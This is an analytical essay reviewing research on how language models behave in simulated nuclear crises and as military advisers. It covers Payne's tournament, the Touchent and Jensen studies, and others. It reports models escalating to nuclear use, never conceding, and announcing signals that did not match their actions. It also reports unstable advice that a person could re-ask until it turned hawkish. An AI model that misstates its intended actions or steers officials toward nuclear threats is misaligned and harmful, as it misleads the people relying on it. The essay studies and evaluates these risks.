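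Researchers then need a measure of escalation, and two reasonable measures can give very different results for the same game. Suppose a player returns to the start line 19 times in a 20-turn game and threatens the enemy's cities once. Its highest action scores 850, but its average score is 42.5, roughly the level of a large military exercise.

### Experiments on earlier models

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2024. Discover Magazine reported that they used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, and had one model play every country in each game. According to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, some games began peacefully and others after an invasion or a cyberattack. A separate model described the consequences of each day's actions.

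The simulated crisis lasted 14 days, and the models could choose from 27 actions. As *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the outcome, every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and the jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. A few games ended in nuclear use. Because each model faced only copies of itself, the study doesn't show how it would have treated a calmer opponent. The Decoder reported that Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, one of the researchers, told Politico that the AI was "always playing Curtis LeMay", a Cold War general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.

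Schneider also worked on *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), the study with the best human comparison. The researchers recruited 214 national security experts, divided them into 48 teams and had them play out a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game, 80 times for each set-up.

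The models' choices broadly matched the experts'. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts' rates. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The comparison included only 48 human teams, so it could have missed moderate differences.

On the remaining actions, the models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts and sometimes less. All three were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Payne summarises the study as finding that models are significantly more aggressive than people. This overstates the results, which show that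 models can be more aggressive but show no clear pattern in the second half of the game.

The models were also poor substitutes for a group of people. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they did, and their discussions were implausibly harmonious. A staff that asks one of these models to simulate a debate among advisers may get the same opinion from every adviser.

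### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of the two states. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, the model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move, and finally announced an intended action and chose a real one. The announcement, which Payne calls a signal, did not have to match the action. The opponent saw both only after making its own move, so it could learn over time how far to trust the signals.

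In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side took an action valued at 450 or more, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. In 16 games a side reached 850, the level of a strategic nuclear threat, and three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding, withdrawing or surrendering, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to the start line, which made up about 7 per cent of moves.

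| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins over other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins over other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

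Claude's signals matched its actions 84 per cent of the time while the stakes were low. Once it took actions valued above 200, it usually did more than it had announced. It often threatened the enemy's cities but never attacked them. Gemini was the hardest to predict and the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about an expected first strike.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it rarely went beyond nuclear signalling and lost to both rivals. In games with a deadline, it escalated to 450 or higher every time and won most of them. It reached 1,000 twice, but only because the program's random "accidents" raised its choices of 950 and 725.

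Nuclear moves seldom made an opponent back down. Payne counts 28 actions at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, and the opponent de-escalated after four of them.

### What the headline figure counts

The 95 per cent figure for tactical nuclear use may overstate actual use, because it counts every option from 450 upward, including those at 850 and 950, which are threats. Payne notes three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the share of games with actual use would fall from 20 of 21 to 17 of 21, or 81 per cent, which is still very high.

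It is also a share of games, not of decisions. The two sides made 658 moves in total. Even if both had gone to 450 or above on the last turn of every game, adding those 42 moves to the 28 that Payne counts would give at most 70, or 11 per cent of all moves. A rare choice can still occur in most games if the games are long. If each move in a 31-move game, about the average length here, carried an independent 5 per cent chance of nuclear use, 80 per cent of such games would include at least one use.

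The accidents also raised the totals. Once a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. It never substituted a milder one. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games and caused two of the three all-out wars. Simulating accidents is reasonable because real ones can also escalate a crisis, but the results should separate what the models chose from what the program added.

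### What the rules rewarded

In Payne's game, a player gained territory by choosing a more severe action than its opponent, and a larger gap in severity brought a larger gain. A player with a large enough territorial lead won outright. Games could also end in surrender, mutual destruction or a comparison of territory when time ran out. No ending rewarded compromise, so making a concession was a way of losing. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the rules did not account for deaths.

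The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. All of them warned of serious consequences for yielding or failing. The first-strike scenario included the statement that success required "decisive nuclear action", and Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in that scenario. Payne suggests that the models may have refused to concede because of their training, or because they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that they were responding to the warnings in the scenario texts.

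The effect of deadlines is also hard to isolate. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines were about scarce minerals, a military standoff, the survival of the regime and an expected nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to those stakes as well as to the deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two. An appendix mentions early runs of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. Those runs suggest that the deadline mattered, but the paper gives no figures for them.

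A deadline also changes which actions make sense. In the minerals scenario, whoever held more territory at the end of turn 15 won everything. A player that was behind on the last turn could win only by choosing a more severe action than its opponent. Because the game ended there, the player would not face the later consequences that such an action can bring in a real war.

The rules can't fully explain the models' behaviour, because the models responded to them differently. Claude and Gemini reached 850 in the alliance scenario within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns of the same scenario without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne's evidence that models differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that models in general readily use nuclear weapons.

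In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report a small test of the rules' effect. They had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear states. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely. They avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations, and they avoided war again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

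League and Dawson's study was not a replication of Payne's. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in two ways, since both moves and aims were free. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model to separate the effects of these differences. If the stated objective explains the difference in results, that would be only partly reassuring, because a staff officer who asks a model for a plan will nearly always tell it what the commander wants to achieve.

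A third set of simulations produced more limited wars. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of runs of detailed scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually came when one side was about to lose the regional war, and it generally stayed limited. Stalemate was common. Keay says human tabletop exercises support this pattern, but the models' instructions included insights from human exercises, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

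### One model in three studies

GPT-5.2 makes it possible to compare designs, because three research teams tested it in 2026.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional state on the last move of a board game. The state had nuclear weapons and its opponent had none, so a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected them to win, and did not mention civilians in the prompt. The state was losing in one version, level with its opponent in another, and going to win even without a launch in a third.

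In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options were to do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. Each model answered every version of each question five times, with the options in random order.

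| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or more in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state for up to 12 to 20 turns | Reached 450 or more in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, in English | Choose the last move, when launching always wins | Launched in 90 of 90 runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

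The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first two are for whole games and the last is for single answers. Someone who had read only one of these studies could have called GPT-5.2 restrained or reckless, depending on the study. It launched whenever the rules made launching decisive and attached no penalty to it, but it hardly ever recommended launching when the question resembled a policy problem.

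Small changes in wording had large effects on some other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs when its side was already winning, and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37 per cent. An officer could add such an instruction without knowing that it affects how often the model launches.

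### Threats and unstable advice

The benchmark from Jensen and colleagues comes closest to ordinary staff work. In it, models threatened nuclear use much more often than they chose it. Threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers about escalation, depending on the model. Two of the five options were nuclear, so a model choosing at random would have picked one of them 40 per cent of the time. All eight models stayed well below that. But no experts answered the same questions, so it is not known whether 8 or 22 per cent is too high.

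The advice also depended on which state the model was advising. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when the state was North Korea and in 10 per cent when it was the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines, and many answers about China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. It still matters to analysts who use a model to predict an adversary, because changing only the country's name can triple the rate.

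Asking again often changed the answer. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent of them the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, an officer who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation, and one who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance. Someone who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one and then show the minister that answer.

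Consistent models are not always cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and was the most likely to recommend no escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

### Playing a leader and advising one

When a model plays a leader, the program carries out the model's choices, but when a model acts as an adviser, a person may question its answer, combine it with other advice or ignore it. Payne made this distinction in comments to Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), saying that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already shape the discussions of human strategists.

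The two tasks also call for different instructions. A player is given a personality, whereas a defence ministry would have no reason to tell its adviser to be dramatic. In Payne's games, Gemini reasoned that its "intuitive with bravado" style was a strategic tool, repeating a phrase from State Beta's profile. The profile does not fully explain this behaviour, because Claude and GPT-5.2 also played Beta and emphasised the style less.

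An adviser can also suggest more than one course of action and attach conditions to each. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A fixed set of options can therefore make a model look less cooperative than it would if it could answer freely.

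In the studies by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues, language models gave recommendations, but no person had to decide whether to follow them. Two US Army War College exercises included people, but they were not controlled experiments. Wilcox and Metcalf report that in one exercise, a team member defended an AI-written plan even after the team had found the flaw in it, saying, "The machine said it was okay". They say the team nearly lost the game because of the mistake. In the other exercise, students ended up with a policy far less aggressive than the one the AI had first recommended. Two exercises are too little evidence to show whether people more often defer to the software or move away from its advice.

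A simple calculation shows why the missing experiment matters. Suppose leaders deciding alone would make a nuclear threat in 5 per cent of crises, and their adviser recommends one in 20 per cent. If they follow the adviser 30 per cent of the time, whatever it recommends, and otherwise decide as before, they will make a threat in 9.5 per cent of crises:

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%

But leaders may treat hawkish advice more warily. If they follow only 5 per cent of recommendations to threaten, but still follow 30 per cent of calmer ones, the rate of threats is 4.75 per cent. The same hawkish adviser would then make threats slightly rarer, because leaders would sometimes follow its calmer advice instead of making a threat. The published studies estimate how often models recommend threats, but not how leaders respond.

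Researchers could test how a language model's advice affects officials' decisions by giving some teams no adviser, some a model that usually recommends restraint, and some a model that usually recommends threats. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, called for experimental wargames on such questions in August 2025. Jensen and colleagues also list the interaction between people and models as a subject for future research.

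### Whether the models are acting out stories about war

One objection to all these studies is that the models are only producing the kind of text that usually follows prompts like the ones they were given. If the prompt describes a nuclear standoff, a dramatic premier and a deadline, the model will write the expected scene. On this view, its moves are weak evidence of what it would tell a real minister.

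In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Touchent used a board game partly because several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike.

The relevant texts could also be nonfiction. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. The effect of reasoning in Japanese fits this kind of explanation, since the rules of the game stayed the same and only the language changed.

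Training texts cannot be the whole explanation. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier US military attempts to replace human wargamers with computer models, which also led to more nuclear use in the games. Those programs had not learned from books about strategy. They were good at pursuing the goal their designers set, but the designers had probably left out most of what makes people hesitate.

The usual reply to the objection is that an adviser that acts out stories would still give misleading advice. This reply is right, but incomplete. A minister who is advised to threaten a neighbouring country is no better off because the model was imitating the strategist Herman Kahn. Military staffs also constantly write scenarios, rehearse plans and describe imagined enemies, so their prompts will often look like the opening of a wargame.

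However, the reply holds only if the habit carries over from playing to advising. GPT-5.2's very different results suggest that it does so only in part, and that the extent depends heavily on how the request is framed. This makes reassuring results less reliable too, because a model that behaves differently when a request looks like a game may show restraint in a test but not in a headquarters.

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. That is a strong criticism of using the games to predict what Washington or Beijing would do. It matters less here, because finding out what a model would advise requires data about models.

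### Carrying the results forward to newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, and the rates for one model are a poor guide even to closely related models. In Touchent's English game, when the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company and generation, launched in none. Claude Sonnet 4 threatened cities in most of Payne's games, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. Some of that difference must come from the tasks, so it is not clear evidence that the newer model is more cautious.

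Newer models have not moved steadily towards human judgement either. GPT-4o resembled the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did. The effect of a country's name may also have changed. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier comparison in which the United States was among the roles that made models most aggressive, but in the 2026 benchmark, models recommended nuclear options least often for the United States.

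A recurring finding in models from 2023 to 2026 is that answers change with the wording, the role and the stated goal. It is reasonable to expect the same of a new model until tests show otherwise. The specific percentages are a much poorer guide to how a new model will behave. Jensen and colleagues warn that their findings apply only to the versions they tested, and that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the underlying model.

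Published tests may also miss the systems that armed forces use. For example, none of the tests by Payne, Touchent, or Jensen and colleagues included Grok, which is available to Maven's users. Payne's tournament used a version of Claude from May 2025, nine months before the results came out. The Pentagon's target for deploying new models is much shorter, at 30 days. At that pace, a ministry would have to test each version itself, in the form its staff will use, asking every question several times and varying the country, the objective and the order of the options.
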